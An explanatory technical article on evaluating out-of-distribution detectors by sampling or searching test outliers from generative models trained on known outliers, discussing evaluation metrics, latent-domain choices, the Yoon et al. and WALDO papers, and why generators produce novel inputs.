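# Generating test outliers with models trained on known outliers

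## How outlier detectors are tested and what a generator can add

An outlier detector judges whether an input, such as a photograph, belongs with the data used to build a machine learning system. Inputs that don't belong are called outliers, anomalies or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Engineers usually use a detector to filter inputs before they reach another model. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a traffic-sign classifier, which will label even a photograph of a cat as some sign unless a detector rejects the photograph first.

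Testing an outlier detector requires both ordinary inputs and outliers. The developer already has a large dataset of ordinary inputs. Outliers could be almost anything, so developers usually borrow an existing dataset of a different kind of data. A less common approach is to train a generative model on known outliers and sample new test inputs from it. Little has been written about this second approach, and much of what follows about it relies on the paper by Yoon and colleagues.

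### Inliers and outliers

The detector's training data comes from a distribution with probability density p_in. An inlier is an input that this distribution could have produced. Two definitions of an outlier are in use. Yoon and colleagues adopt the support-based one, in which an outlier is any input outside the support S_in = {x : p_in(x) > 0}. In the low-density definition, an outlier is any input x with p_in(x) ≤ η, where η is a small fixed number. The two definitions coincide when η = 0.

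When the density threshold η is above zero, the two definitions can give completely different results. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses the standard normal distribution as an illustration. Its density is positive on the entire real line, so under the support-based definition no number is an outlier, not even 1,000. But about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. If η equals the density at those two points, roughly 0.058, every number outside that range is an outlier, including about one in twenty ordinary draws from the distribution.

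*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that the low-density definition also has a defect because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. If an invertible function f maps x to f(x), then in one dimension the new density is p_in(x) divided by |f′(x)|, so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises it. If f is the distribution's own cumulative distribution function, the new density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. No point then has lower density than any other, although each still represents the same object. A definition based on the support avoids this problem, which is why Yoon and colleagues prefer it.

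Neither definition is much use in practice for checking photographs, because nobody knows p_in for them, so testers go by content instead. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) stress the difference between an input from a different distribution and a rare input from the training distribution. In an example from the *Unifying Review*, the training distribution is cats. A dog comes from a different distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed, is only an uncommon cat. A workable definition for testing is that an outlier is an input that the training distribution could not have produced, or would produce only with negligible density. The dog is an outlier under this definition, but the LaPerm should not be, so a detector that rejects the LaPerm has made an error.

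### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector f assigns each input x a score f(x), with higher scores for inputs more likely to be outliers, and flags x when the score exceeds a threshold. One popular scoring method takes a classifier's highest class probability and treats a low value as a sign of an outlier. Another, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far the classifier's internal features for x lie from those of the training data, accounting for how the features vary together.

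The threshold depends on the application, so researchers mostly report a measure that doesn't need one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the detector ranks nearly every outlier as more ordinary than the inliers.

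Suppose three inliers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three outliers score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an outlier with an inlier. The outlier at 0.4 beats the inliers at 0.1 and 0.3 and loses to the one at 0.6, which makes two wins. The outliers at 0.7 and 0.9 beat all three inliers each, which adds six. AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

The other common measure, FPR95, does fix a threshold. The tester sets it so that the detector accepts 95% of inliers, then measures the share of outliers it also accepts. With only three inliers, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.6. The detector then also accepts the outlier at 0.4, so FPR95 is one third. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) uses FPR95 as its main measure and reports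 that its detector, ODIN, reduced it from 34.7% to 4.3% in one comparison with an earlier baseline.

Papers use the name FPR95 for two different quantities, so their figures may not be comparable. Liang and colleagues treat inliers as the positive class, which gives the definition above. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats outliers as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of inliers that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same under either convention, as long as higher scores indicate the positive class.

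Both measures are averages over the test outliers, so they can hide a severe failure. If 999 of 1,000 test outliers score above every inlier and one scores below every inlier, AUROC is 0.999, even though the detector ranks that one outlier as the most ordinary input in the test.

### The standard protocol

The most familiar test takes its inliers from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The outliers come from SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. A developer trains the detector on CIFAR-10's training images, scores the held-out CIFAR-10 images and the SVHN test images, and reports AUROC. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, describes this general practice of keeping one dataset whole for training and taking the outliers from other datasets.

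The CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair became popular because generative models unexpectedly failed on it. These models estimate p_in directly, so they can be used to detect outliers by flagging inputs with low estimated density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported the failure, which apparently occurs because the models pick up low-level image statistics more than content. When Yoon and colleagues reran two of them, Glow and PixelCNN++, AUROC was 0.069 and 0.076, which means that both usually assigned higher density to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Later detectors solved the benchmark, several with AUROC above 0.99, and at that level the test can hardly separate one detector from another.

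Testers now add more outlier sets. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues prescribe two "near" sets (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), whose images show distinct objects as CIFAR-10's do, and four "far" sets (handwritten digits, SVHN, textures and scenes). Because a borrowed outlier set may contain inliers, they also removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes that overlapped in content with the inlier classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports results on the same six sets. One of its baselines, MDS, has an AUROC of 0.84 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on textures, so a detector's measured performance depends on the outlier set even when the sets are well chosen.

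### Results that do not carry over

That dependence is the better known of the protocol's two gaps. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) demonstrated it early and thoroughly. The paper objected to tests that use the same outlier dataset to tune a detector and to measure its performance. Its scheme, OD-test, uses three datasets. A source dataset supplies the inliers. A validation dataset of outliers is available for any fitting the method needs, which for many methods is just setting the threshold. The evaluator then measures accuracy on held-out inliers and a target dataset of unseen outliers, and repeats the test for all compatible combinations of datasets.

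Shafaei and colleagues trained an ordinary binary classifier to tell the source dataset from the validation outliers. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on those two datasets but fell to an average of 68% on a third, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison covered 46 pairs of datasets and 308 triplets, and the average was the same for both network designs they tried. This classifier is an extreme case, since it learns what the validation outliers look like and most detectors do not. In general, the drop was largest for the methods with the most freedom to fit the validation outliers. But no method did well on the larger images, and the best, ODIN, averaged below 80%.

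The problem remains even when detectors are tuned without outliers. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared detectors tuned this way on 16 pairs of inlier and outlier datasets, and none was best on every pair. The Mahalanobis method had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when the developers had a tenth of the training data. The paper also uses two small, artificial, two-dimensional datasets to show that this isn't due to how the detectors were implemented. In one, the outliers lie far from both the inliers and the classifier's decision boundary, and a distance-based detector has an AUROC of 1 while a confidence-based detector has 0. In the other, the outliers are concentrated near the boundary with a few stray inliers close by, and the confidence-based detector has an AUROC of 1 while the distance-based detector has 0.325.

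Li and colleagues give a reason to expect the same of large networks. Only some of a network's internal features help separate inliers from a given set of outliers, and which features help depends on the set. When they selected the 32 feature directions that best distinguished the outlier dataset ImageNet-OOD from inliers, detection of that dataset improved, but detection of textures and wildlife photographs got markedly worse.

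The standard pair also shows the effect. Yoon and colleagues replaced SVHN with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and kept the detectors the same. CSI, the strongest detector on SVHN, fell from 0.998 to 0.890, and a Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.993 to 0.796. The Mahalanobis detector had used 1,000 SVHN images to set some of its parameters, a practice that OD-test guards against. Other detectors' scores barely changed, so a good SVHN result is sometimes informative, but the result alone doesn't show when.

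### One dataset, thinly sampled

Adding more outlier datasets would address the first gap but not the other. A dataset of house numbers is a finite sample of images that can vary in digit, typeface, digit colour, wall colour, viewing angle and sharpness, and most of these factors vary continuously. Even ten settings for each of the six would give a million combinations, about 38 times the number of images in SVHN's test set. Yoon and colleagues give the example of cats, whose eye and fur colours combine in more ways than any photo collection covers. A detector might accept every pale digit on a cyan wall, and the test would miss this failure if the dataset had few or no such images.

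One established way to test a detector on outliers beyond the test set is to alter each test image slightly. The evaluator searches for a change of, say, at most 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that makes the detector accept the image. This covers only images very close to the known outliers, such as the same house number with a little noise added, and never produces a different house number.

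### Generators and the outlier space

A generative model offers a way to move further. Three families matter here.

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input into a short vector, called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction. Developers can then discard the encoder and generate new inputs by feeding the decoder codes they choose. To generate test outliers, they train the autoencoder on known outliers. Autoencoders used as detectors are instead trained on inliers, and a large reconstruction error is treated as a sign of an outlier.

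A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, with no encoder. The generator turns random latent codes into inputs, and the discriminator learns to tell these inputs from real training examples. The generator learns to produce inputs that the discriminator mistakes for real ones.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise added to real examples in varying amounts. To generate a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. If the sampling procedure adds no further randomness, the starting noise serves as the latent code, though it is usually as large as the image itself.

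In each case there is a learned map g from latent codes to inputs, and "generator" can stand for all such maps, a decoder included. The evaluator also decides which codes to allow. Call that set of codes the latent domain, Z. The outlier space is then everything that the generator produces from it:

T_g = {g(z) : z ∈ Z}.

Yoon and colleagues, who call this set a variation model, trained a GAN to generate images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, using codes of 64 numbers, and let Z be the surface of a sphere. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the outlier space is only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. The sheet is continuous, though, whereas the test set was made up of separate points.

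The choice of Z matters as much as the choice of g. Suppose a decoder trained on house numbers takes a code of two numbers, both of which lie between −1 and 1 for every training image. If an evaluator allows codes from −3 to 3 instead of only those from −1 to 1, the outlier space grows to include images for which the decoder had no nearby training examples. With either range, the evaluator can draw codes at random and compute AUROC as before, or search Z for the image with the lowest detector score, which is the one the detector most confidently classifies as an inlier. The search would find the single bad case in the example of 1,000 outliers.

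Accepting a generated input counts against a detector only if the input is an outlier, resembles outliers that could occur, and is not a copy of a known one. A generator can easily meet two of these conditions and fail the third. A generator that memorised SVHN would return valid house numbers that add nothing to the test set. Random static is new and certainly not a CIFAR-10 photograph, but cameras rarely produce it. A new, realistic picture of a truck is not an outlier, because trucks are a CIFAR-10 class, so a detector is right to accept it. An evaluator can look for copies by comparing each generated image with its nearest neighbours in the training data. It is harder to tell whether an image is an outlier, because p_in is unknown and the evaluator cannot rely on the detector being tested.

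## Autoencoder decoders trained on outliers

Of the three families of generator, only the autoencoder's training also produces an encoder, which shows where each known outlier lies in the latent space. An evaluator can then choose how far from the known outliers to look for new ones. Few papers use this approach. A 2021 submission by Yoon and his co-authors apparently did, and another paper presents WALDO, which trains an outlier decoder alongside an inlier decoder.

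### From known outliers to new ones

Let x₁, …, x_N be the known outliers, such as the SVHN training images. If e is the encoder, which outputs codes of k numbers, and g is the decoder, training minimises the average reconstruction error,

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(e(xᵢ))‖²,

which sums the squared differences between the pixels of each image and its reconstruction. No inlier enters this formula, so nothing in training discourages the decoder from producing inliers.

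The code has to be much shorter than the image. If the code had 3,072 numbers, the networks could copy a CIFAR-sized image, and the decoder could then produce any image, including static. Yoon and colleagues describe an autoencoder that compresses such images to 128 numbers. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out images. They used it as a detector, but the same design trained on SVHN would give an outlier generator.

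Before discarding the encoder, the evaluator runs it once more on the known outliers and records their codes to help choose the latent domain.

Minimising squared error tends to make the decoder's images blurry. If a code leaves an edge's exact position uncertain, the output with the lowest expected error is an average of the possible images, which blurs the edge. Blur alone can change a detector's score. Yoon and colleagues note that Glow, PixelCNN++ and autoencoder detectors often misclassify very blurry or nearly uniform images as inliers. Another detector might flag the same blur as abnormal. Before generating new images, an evaluator can measure this effect by comparing the detector's scores for each known outlier and its reconstruction.

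### Three latent domains

A small artificial example shows how the choice of latent domain affects the results. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, the inliers are the pairs in which both numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the known outliers are (−6, −6), (−5, −5), (5, 5) and (6, 6). An autoencoder can reconstruct these outliers exactly from a one-number code if the encoder divides the pair's average by 10 and the decoder turns a code z into (10z, 10z). The known outliers then have codes −0.6, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and the evaluator could allow any code from −1 to 1. But the decoder produces an inlier from every code between −0.1 and 0.1, even though training used no inliers.

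The narrowest latent domain consists of all codes within a small distance r of an encoded outlier. With r = 0.02, the decoder in the example produces pairs such as (5.1, 5.1) and no inliers. With images, a small change to the code might alter a digit's colour or slant, whereas the usual attacks on detectors change each pixel separately.

A sufficiently small r guarantees that no inliers appear, provided that the decoder is Lipschitz: moving a code by a distance r moves the output by at most Lr, for some constant L. Let ε be the distance between a known outlier x and its reconstruction, and let D be the distance from x to the nearest inlier. Everything the decoder produces from the neighbourhood of x's code lies within ε + Lr of x, so none of it can be an inlier if

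ε + Lr < D.

In the example, ε is 0, L is about 14.1, and D is about 5.66 for the outlier (5, 5), so any r below 0.4 is safe. For photographs, nobody knows D, and the available bounds on L are usually far too loose to help. The inequality explains why small neighbourhoods are safer, but an evaluator can rarely use it to choose r.

A broader option is to fit a probability density to the recorded codes and draw new codes from it. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues generated new data this way in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2020). The new codes can fall between those of known outliers and so combine their features, and most will resemble codes from training.

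This works only if the density matches the distribution of the codes. A single normal distribution fitted to the four codes in the example has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.55, so it is densest in the gap between the two pairs of codes, where the decoder produces inliers. Inlier leakage, the share of inputs generated as outliers that are actually inliers, is about 14%. A mixture of two normal distributions, one for each pair of codes, would reduce it to almost zero. An evaluator who wants to search the outlier space, not just sample from it, also needs a cut-off, because a normal density is positive everywhere.

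The broadest option is to allow every code that the encoder could output. Many encoders, including the one that Yoon and colleagues describe, end with the tanh function, which maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The evaluator can then draw each of the code's k numbers uniformly from that range. In the example, this adds pairs such as (9, 9), an outlier well beyond the known ones, but a tenth of the draws are inliers. That is still fewer than the single normal distribution produced, so concentrating the draws around the known codes doesn't always reduce the number of inliers.

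For real images, the box is vastly larger than the region that training covers. If codes have 128 dimensions, a smaller box around one training image's code, spanning a tenth of the range in every dimension, fills 10⁻¹²⁸ of the whole box. Such boxes around all 65,930 SVHN images in Yoon and colleagues' training split together fill less than 10⁻¹²³. A uniformly drawn code will practically never be close to a training code, so the resulting image depends on how the decoder extrapolates, and a low reconstruction error on known outliers is very little evidence of how it does that.

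The autoencoder detector is some evidence that decoders can extrapolate to a different kind of image. Yoon and colleagues trained it only on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC on SVHN was 0.080, which means that it reconstructed a house number more accurately than a held-out CIFAR-10 photograph in about 92% of comparisons. Some codes in its box must therefore decode to good approximations of house numbers. The equivalent for an outlier generator would be a decoder trained on house numbers that could produce CIFAR-10 photographs. That may be less likely, because house numbers are simpler and easier to reconstruct.

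### What a variational autoencoder changes

An ordinary autoencoder's loss puts no requirement on codes that lie between or beyond the training codes. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds one. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for every number in the code. Training draws the code at random from the corresponding normal distributions before decoding it, and adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

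½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − ln sⱼ²).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the input's code distribution is from the standard normal. It is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. The reconstruction error keeps the penalty from reaching zero, because at zero every input would have the same code distribution and the code would carry no information about the input.

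The random draws train the decoder to produce similar images from all codes near a known outlier's mean, which makes sampling new codes close to that mean more reliable. The penalty pulls the known outliers' codes towards one standard normal distribution, so an evaluator can draw new codes from that distribution without fitting a density first. The match is only approximate, and some draws still fall in gaps between the known outliers' codes, so fitting a density to the codes can help with a VAE too.

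The VAE also changes which latent domain is sensible. A draw from a standard normal distribution in 128 dimensions nearly always has a length close to √128, or about 11.3. The all-zero code has the highest density, but a random draw almost never comes near it. An evaluator who searches the latent space should therefore keep to codes of roughly the typical length.

Using a VAE instead of an ordinary autoencoder does not rule out inlier leakage, because both losses use only known outliers. The VAE's loss makes random codes more likely to decode to images that resemble known outliers, but this reduces leakage only if those images are themselves outliers.

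### A 2021 submission and its traces

In September 2021 Yoon, Choi, Lee, Noh and Park submitted *Adversarial Distributions Against Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, which proposed testing detectors over a larger space of outliers. Their 2022 paper uses a GAN to generate new house numbers and faces, but its appendix contains several details that don't fit this method. These details are probably left over from the earlier version, and they suggest that its generator was an autoencoder's decoder.

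The appendix describes how Yoon and colleagues processed images to train "the binary classifiers and the autoencoders in the adversarial search", but the search in the main text uses neither. Its outlier spaces come from a GAN and from simple transformations of existing images. The appendix also describes a rule that rejects the final state of a search if it lies outside a set T_h, which the paper never defines. The appendix takes this final state as the generated outlier, whereas the main text takes the lowest-scoring state that the search visited.

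The researchers most likely trained an autoencoder on known outliers, searched its latent space for codes with low detector scores, and used a binary classifier h to decide which results to keep. T_h would then be the set of codes whose images the classifier labelled as outliers. This is an inference from a few sentences. The appendix doesn't connect the classifier to T_h or specify which images the autoencoders trained on.

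A rule like this would make sense for a decoder with a broad latent domain. A good detector gives its lowest scores to inliers, so if some codes in the domain decode to inliers, a worst-case search will tend to end there. In the example with pairs of numbers, a search against a perfect detector would end at codes near 0, and the evaluator would record a failure even though the detector was right. Rejecting such final states removes these false failures, but each rejection wastes a whole search, and the result depends on the classifier's accuracy. The 2022 paper's main text describes no such filter and relies on a careful choice of generator to ensure that every output is an outlier.

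According to the same appendix, training flipped each image left to right with 50% probability. If the autoencoders did train on house numbers, the decoder would also have learned to produce mirrored digits. These are still outliers for a CIFAR-10 detector, but they rarely occur on real houses.

Neither paper appears among the journal, conference and workshop papers in the first author's CV, Yoon (2024), so apparently no peer-reviewed venue had accepted either by November 2024. That is a reason for some caution, because so much of the evidence on generated outliers comes from the 2022 paper.

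### WALDO and its outlier decoder

Training a decoder on known outliers requires a collection of them. Rizzo, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Outlier Detection and Generation*, try to do without one. Their method, WALDO, starts from a set of labelled inliers and a second, unlabelled set that mixes inliers and outliers. If ν is the share of outliers in the mixture, its distribution is

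P_u = (1 − ν)P_i + νP_o,

where P_i and P_o are the distributions of inliers and outliers. The aim is to learn to generate from both P_i and P_o without any labelled examples from P_o.

WALDO has one encoder and two decoders, G_i for inliers and G_o for outliers. It builds on the Wasserstein autoencoder, named after a distance between distributions, which is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if each were a pile of sand. Its loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty that makes the codes of all inputs, taken together, follow a chosen distribution P_Z, whereas a VAE penalizes each input's code distribution separately. WALDO's fourth network, a discriminator D like the one in a GAN, learns to tell encoded inputs from random draws from P_Z, and the encoder learns to make them hard to tell apart.

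At each training step, WALDO takes a batch of labelled inliers and unlabelled inputs, encodes them, and reconstructs them with the decoders. Labelled inliers always go to the inlier decoder. An unlabelled input goes to whichever decoder reconstructs it better, after an adjustment. Let yⱼ be 1 if input xⱼ goes to the outlier decoder and 0 if it goes to the inlier decoder, and let zⱼ be its code. The step then changes the encoder and both decoders to reduce

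(1/n) Σⱼ [ yⱼ‖xⱼ − G_o(zⱼ)‖² + (1 − yⱼ)‖xⱼ − G_i(zⱼ)‖² − λ ln D(zⱼ) ],

where D(zⱼ) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that zⱼ came from P_Z, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The adjustment is necessary because the inlier decoder has more training data and would otherwise reconstruct most unlabelled inputs better, including outliers. WALDO adds a handicap to the inlier decoder's error, equal to the outlier decoder's smallest error on the unlabelled inputs minus the inlier decoder's smallest error on the labelled inliers. If these smallest errors are 5 and 2, the handicap is 3. An unlabelled input with an error of 4 from the inlier decoder and 6 from the outlier decoder then goes to the outlier decoder, because 4 + 3 is more than 6.

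WALDO is therefore not a pure case of a decoder trained on outliers, because the shared encoder trains on inliers, and so does the outlier decoder whenever an inlier is wrongly assigned to it. An evaluator with labelled outliers could prevent these wrong assignments by using the labels to assign inputs.

Wrong assignments can be common. In one experiment, Rizzo and colleagues applied WALDO to a retailer's weekly sales patterns, with 10,234 inliers and 62 outliers. They labelled 2,047 of the inliers and left everything else unlabelled. WALDO assigned all the outliers to the outlier decoder, but also many inliers. Just 1% of the unlabelled inliers would be 82, more than all the outliers. A generator built from this decoder could easily produce more inliers than outliers.

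The benchmark results also vary. Rizzo and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the top of the ranking consists mostly of true outliers. A random ranking would score about 0.05 when 5% of the inputs are outliers. With that share of outliers, WALDO scored 0.90 on handwritten digits, with zeros as the inliers, but only 0.13 on CIFAR-10. The digit score fell to 0.63 when 5% of the inputs labeled as inliers were actually outliers, and to 0.36 when 10% were. These scores measure detection, not generation, but the outlier decoder learns from the inputs that the method classifies as outliers, so when detection is poor, the decoder probably learns from inliers too.

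Rizzo and colleagues also justify the training with a theorem, but its inequality cannot hold in general. According to the theorem, the Wasserstein distance between the unlabelled mixture and the outlier decoder's output is at least a weighted sum of other distances, including the distance between the true outliers and that output. Making the first distance small would then make the others small. But a decoder that reproduced the mixture exactly would be at distance 0 from the mixture and still at a positive distance from the true outliers, because it would produce inliers with probability 1 − ν.

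### What WALDO generates

The most intuitive example uses CelebA, with faces without glasses as inliers and faces with glasses as outliers. Rizzo and colleagues encode a face without glasses and pass the code to the outlier decoder, which produces a similar face with glasses. When they encode a face with glasses and use the inlier decoder, the glasses disappear. They present this as an illustration and don't report how often it succeeds. If it worked reliably, an evaluator could create matched pairs by decoding the same code with both decoders, then check that a detector trained on faces without glasses gives the version with glasses a higher score. Both images would come from a decoder, so blur would be less likely to explain the difference in scores than in a comparison with the original photograph.

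The faces in this example come from the codes of real photographs. Rizzo and colleagues claim that the inlier decoder also turns random codes into inliers and that the outlier decoder turns them into outliers. Their preferred version of the training makes this less certain for codes drawn from P_Z, because it applies the penalty only to the codes of labelled inliers. In their measurements, this version placed the outliers' codes farther from the centre of P_Z than the inliers' codes. A random draw from P_Z therefore resembles an encoded inlier, and the outlier decoder has to extrapolate to turn it into an outlier, which the glasses example suggests it can sometimes do.

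To test random generation, the researchers instead drew codes from normal distributions based on the encoded data, one for inliers and one for outliers. They used KDD99, a collection of network traffic records with 121 features each, in which attacks are the outliers. They encoded the two groups separately, which required knowing which records were attacks. They decoded the new codes and compared 1,000 samples with the real data.

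In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, the generated attacks formed a tighter cluster than the inliers. Rizzo and colleagues took this to mean that the generated attacks matched real attacks less closely than the generated inliers matched real inliers. They suggested this was because training doesn't directly minimise the distance between real and generated attacks. They still concluded that WALDO can create attacks effectively. The plot is weak evidence either way, since t-SNE does not preserve the relative spread of clusters. But if the generated attacks really are less varied than real ones, they would be a poor supplement to a test set.

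The normal distribution also fits these codes imperfectly. The KDD99 encoder's last layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so the codes of real records contain no negative numbers, but a draw from a normal distribution can contain several. The decoder never received such codes in training, so its output may be unrealistic. The output may also be unrealistic because network records contain categories, such as the protocol, while the decoder outputs continuous numbers between −1 and 1. A generated record might therefore be partly one protocol and partly another, which is impossible for a real connection. Rizzo and colleagues don't report checking whether the generated attacks were possible connections, and they did not use them to test a detector.

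## Why a generator can produce inputs absent from its training data

Trained generators regularly produce images that differ from every training example, even though they could meet their training objective very well by copying. An autoencoder's loss measures how closely it reproduces the known outliers, and a GAN's discriminator cannot distinguish an exact copy from the real image. There is evidence for four explanations. A generator can interpolate between the codes of known examples, and it can recombine features from different examples. It may lack the capacity to store each example separately, so it has to rely on structure they share. Its architecture may also bias it towards some kinds of image regardless of the data.

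Most of this evidence comes from ordinary image collections, because few people have studied generators of test outliers. It is still relevant. An image, such as a picture of a house number, is an outlier only in relation to a particular detector, and training works the same way whether or not the images later serve as outliers.

### Three known outliers and a linear decoder

Suppose each input consists of three numbers and the known outliers are (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 1). Let the autoencoder be linear, apart from added constants, with a code of two numbers. If the encoder keeps the first two numbers of each input, the decoder

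g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, 1)

reconstructs all three outliers exactly. Three points that don't lie on one line determine a plane, so any other linear decoder that reconstructs them exactly must produce the same plane, though it may attach different codes to the points. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, note that a linear autoencoder is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard way of fitting a line or plane to data, and that it reconstructs any outlier that happens to lie on the fitted line.

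The known outliers have the codes (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), which form a triangle. Any code inside it is a weighted average of the three corners, with weights

1 − z₂/2, 1 − z₁/2 and (z₁ + z₂)/2 − 1.

The code (1.5, 1), for example, has weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and produces the new input (1.5, 1, 1). A code lies outside the triangle if any of its weights is negative.

An evaluator who allows the whole box [0, 2] × [0, 2] doubles the area. The added half contains the codes with z₁ + z₂ < 2. For example, the code (0, 0) has weights 1, 1 and −1 and produces (0, 0, 1), which averaging the known outliers could not produce. Each of its two zeros occurs in a known outlier, but no known outlier has both. The triangle therefore gives interpolations, and the rest of the box gives new combinations of values that training covered separately. A uniform draw from the box is equally likely to give either.

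The combinations that the box adds depend on what the code's numbers represent. Suppose the code instead records the sum u and the difference v of an input's first two numbers. The plane is the same, and the triangle between the known codes gives the same inputs, but the smallest box around the codes is now 2 ≤ u ≤ 4 and −2 ≤ v ≤ 2. Compared with the old box, it gains (3, 1, 1) and loses (0, 0, 1). In a deep network, nobody chooses what each number in the code represents, so recombining those numbers may not recombine features that a person would name.

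The data alone don't determine any of these new points. For any constant c, the decoder

g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, 1 + c(2 − z₁)(2 − z₂))

also reconstructs the three outliers exactly, because the extra term is zero at all three codes. With c = 1, the code (0, 0) produces (0, 0, 5). Only the restriction to linear decoders forces c to be 0. Researchers call a preference of this kind, among solutions that fit the training data equally well, an inductive bias. In a deep network it comes from the layers, the size of the code and the training procedure, and it decides what the generator produces away from the training codes.

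### Interpolation between codes

With a linear decoder, the midpoint of two codes produces the average of the two inputs. For photographs that would be a double exposure, which is new but rarely occurs in practice. A deep decoder isn't linear, so the midpoint could produce a single coherent image with intermediate features, although the ordinary reconstruction loss doesn't require this.

Some developers also train the decoder to produce realistic images from averaged codes. Somepalli, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Adversarial Mirrored AutoEncoders*, average the codes of three training images with random weights, decode the result, and train the decoder against a discriminator, as in a GAN. The averages fill the triangle between the three codes, as in the example above. They train their autoencoder on inliers because they use it as a detector, but an evaluator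 could add the same adversarial loss when training on known outliers.

Models can also interpolate when their training doesn't encourage it. Yoon, Noh and Park trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on two separate clusters of points in a plane. It reconstructed some points in the gap between the clusters more accurately than some points inside them. The researchers attribute this to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder. If the decoder is continuous and the allowed codes form an interval, its outputs form an unbroken curve, which must cross the gap to reach both clusters.

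How often a generator produces inputs that lie between its training examples can depend on how far apart those examples are. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained GANs and VAEs on pictures of coloured discs whose share of red they controlled. When the training discs were 30% or 40% red, the models most often produced discs that were about 35% red, although no training disc was. When the training discs were 30% or 90% red, the generated discs clustered around those two values.

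This is compatible with the continuity argument, because a generator can pass from one cluster to the other within a range of codes so small that random draws rarely land there. A worst-case search might still find those codes, so a sample of ordinary-looking outputs is weak evidence about which intermediate images a search could reach.

### Recombination of features

Zhao and colleagues also tested when generators combine familiar features in new ways. Their discs had five possible sizes, nine horizontal and nine vertical positions, and five shares of red, for a total of 2,025 combinations. They trained models on between 10 and 400 randomly chosen combinations and recorded which ones the models generated. To exclude stray errors, they counted a combination only if it appeared at least a tenth as often as an average training combination.

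With 10 to 20 training combinations, the models reproduced those combinations almost exactly and added hardly any others. With about 100, they generated many new ones and still produced nearly all the old ones. The same pattern appeared in models trained on images of three handwritten digits side by side, using 10 to 160 of the 1,000 possible three-digit numbers.

A test with rendered scenes of simple solids shows the change more directly. The researchers restricted one pair of shapes to about a quarter of the available colour pairs and let every other pair of shapes take all of them. The generator rarely produced the restricted shapes in new colour pairs when the dataset had 16 possible combinations of shapes and colours, but produced them in all the colour pairs almost evenly when it had 81.

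These results depended on how many different combinations the training set contained. Halving or doubling the number of images made no difference. This suggests that if thousands of photographs of known outliers show only a dozen combinations of colour and shape, a generator trained on them might produce only the same dozen. However, the thresholds come from simple artificial images, and real photographs vary in many more features at once.

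Yoon, Noh and Park found recombination in autoencoders. They left out one digit at a time from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, trained an autoencoder on the other nine, and used its reconstruction error to detect the missing one. If the autoencoder could reproduce only familiar digits, AUROC would be close to 1. It was 0.542 for the digit 7 and 0.537 for the digit 9, so the autoencoder reconstructed these unseen digits about as accurately as the digits it had trained on. They point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. For the digit 1, AUROC was only 0.131, though this is probably partly because a single stroke is easy to reconstruct.

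They also made images that were plainly not digits by joining the top of one digit to the bottom of another, or by blanking out half of a digit. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits had an AUROC of 0.761 on the joined images and 0.523 on the half-blank ones. In their view, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct each part of an image whether or not the parts belong together.

To reconstruct images absent from its training data, a decoder must have codes that produce close approximations of them. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder had such codes for house numbers, though a random code may rarely produce such an image.

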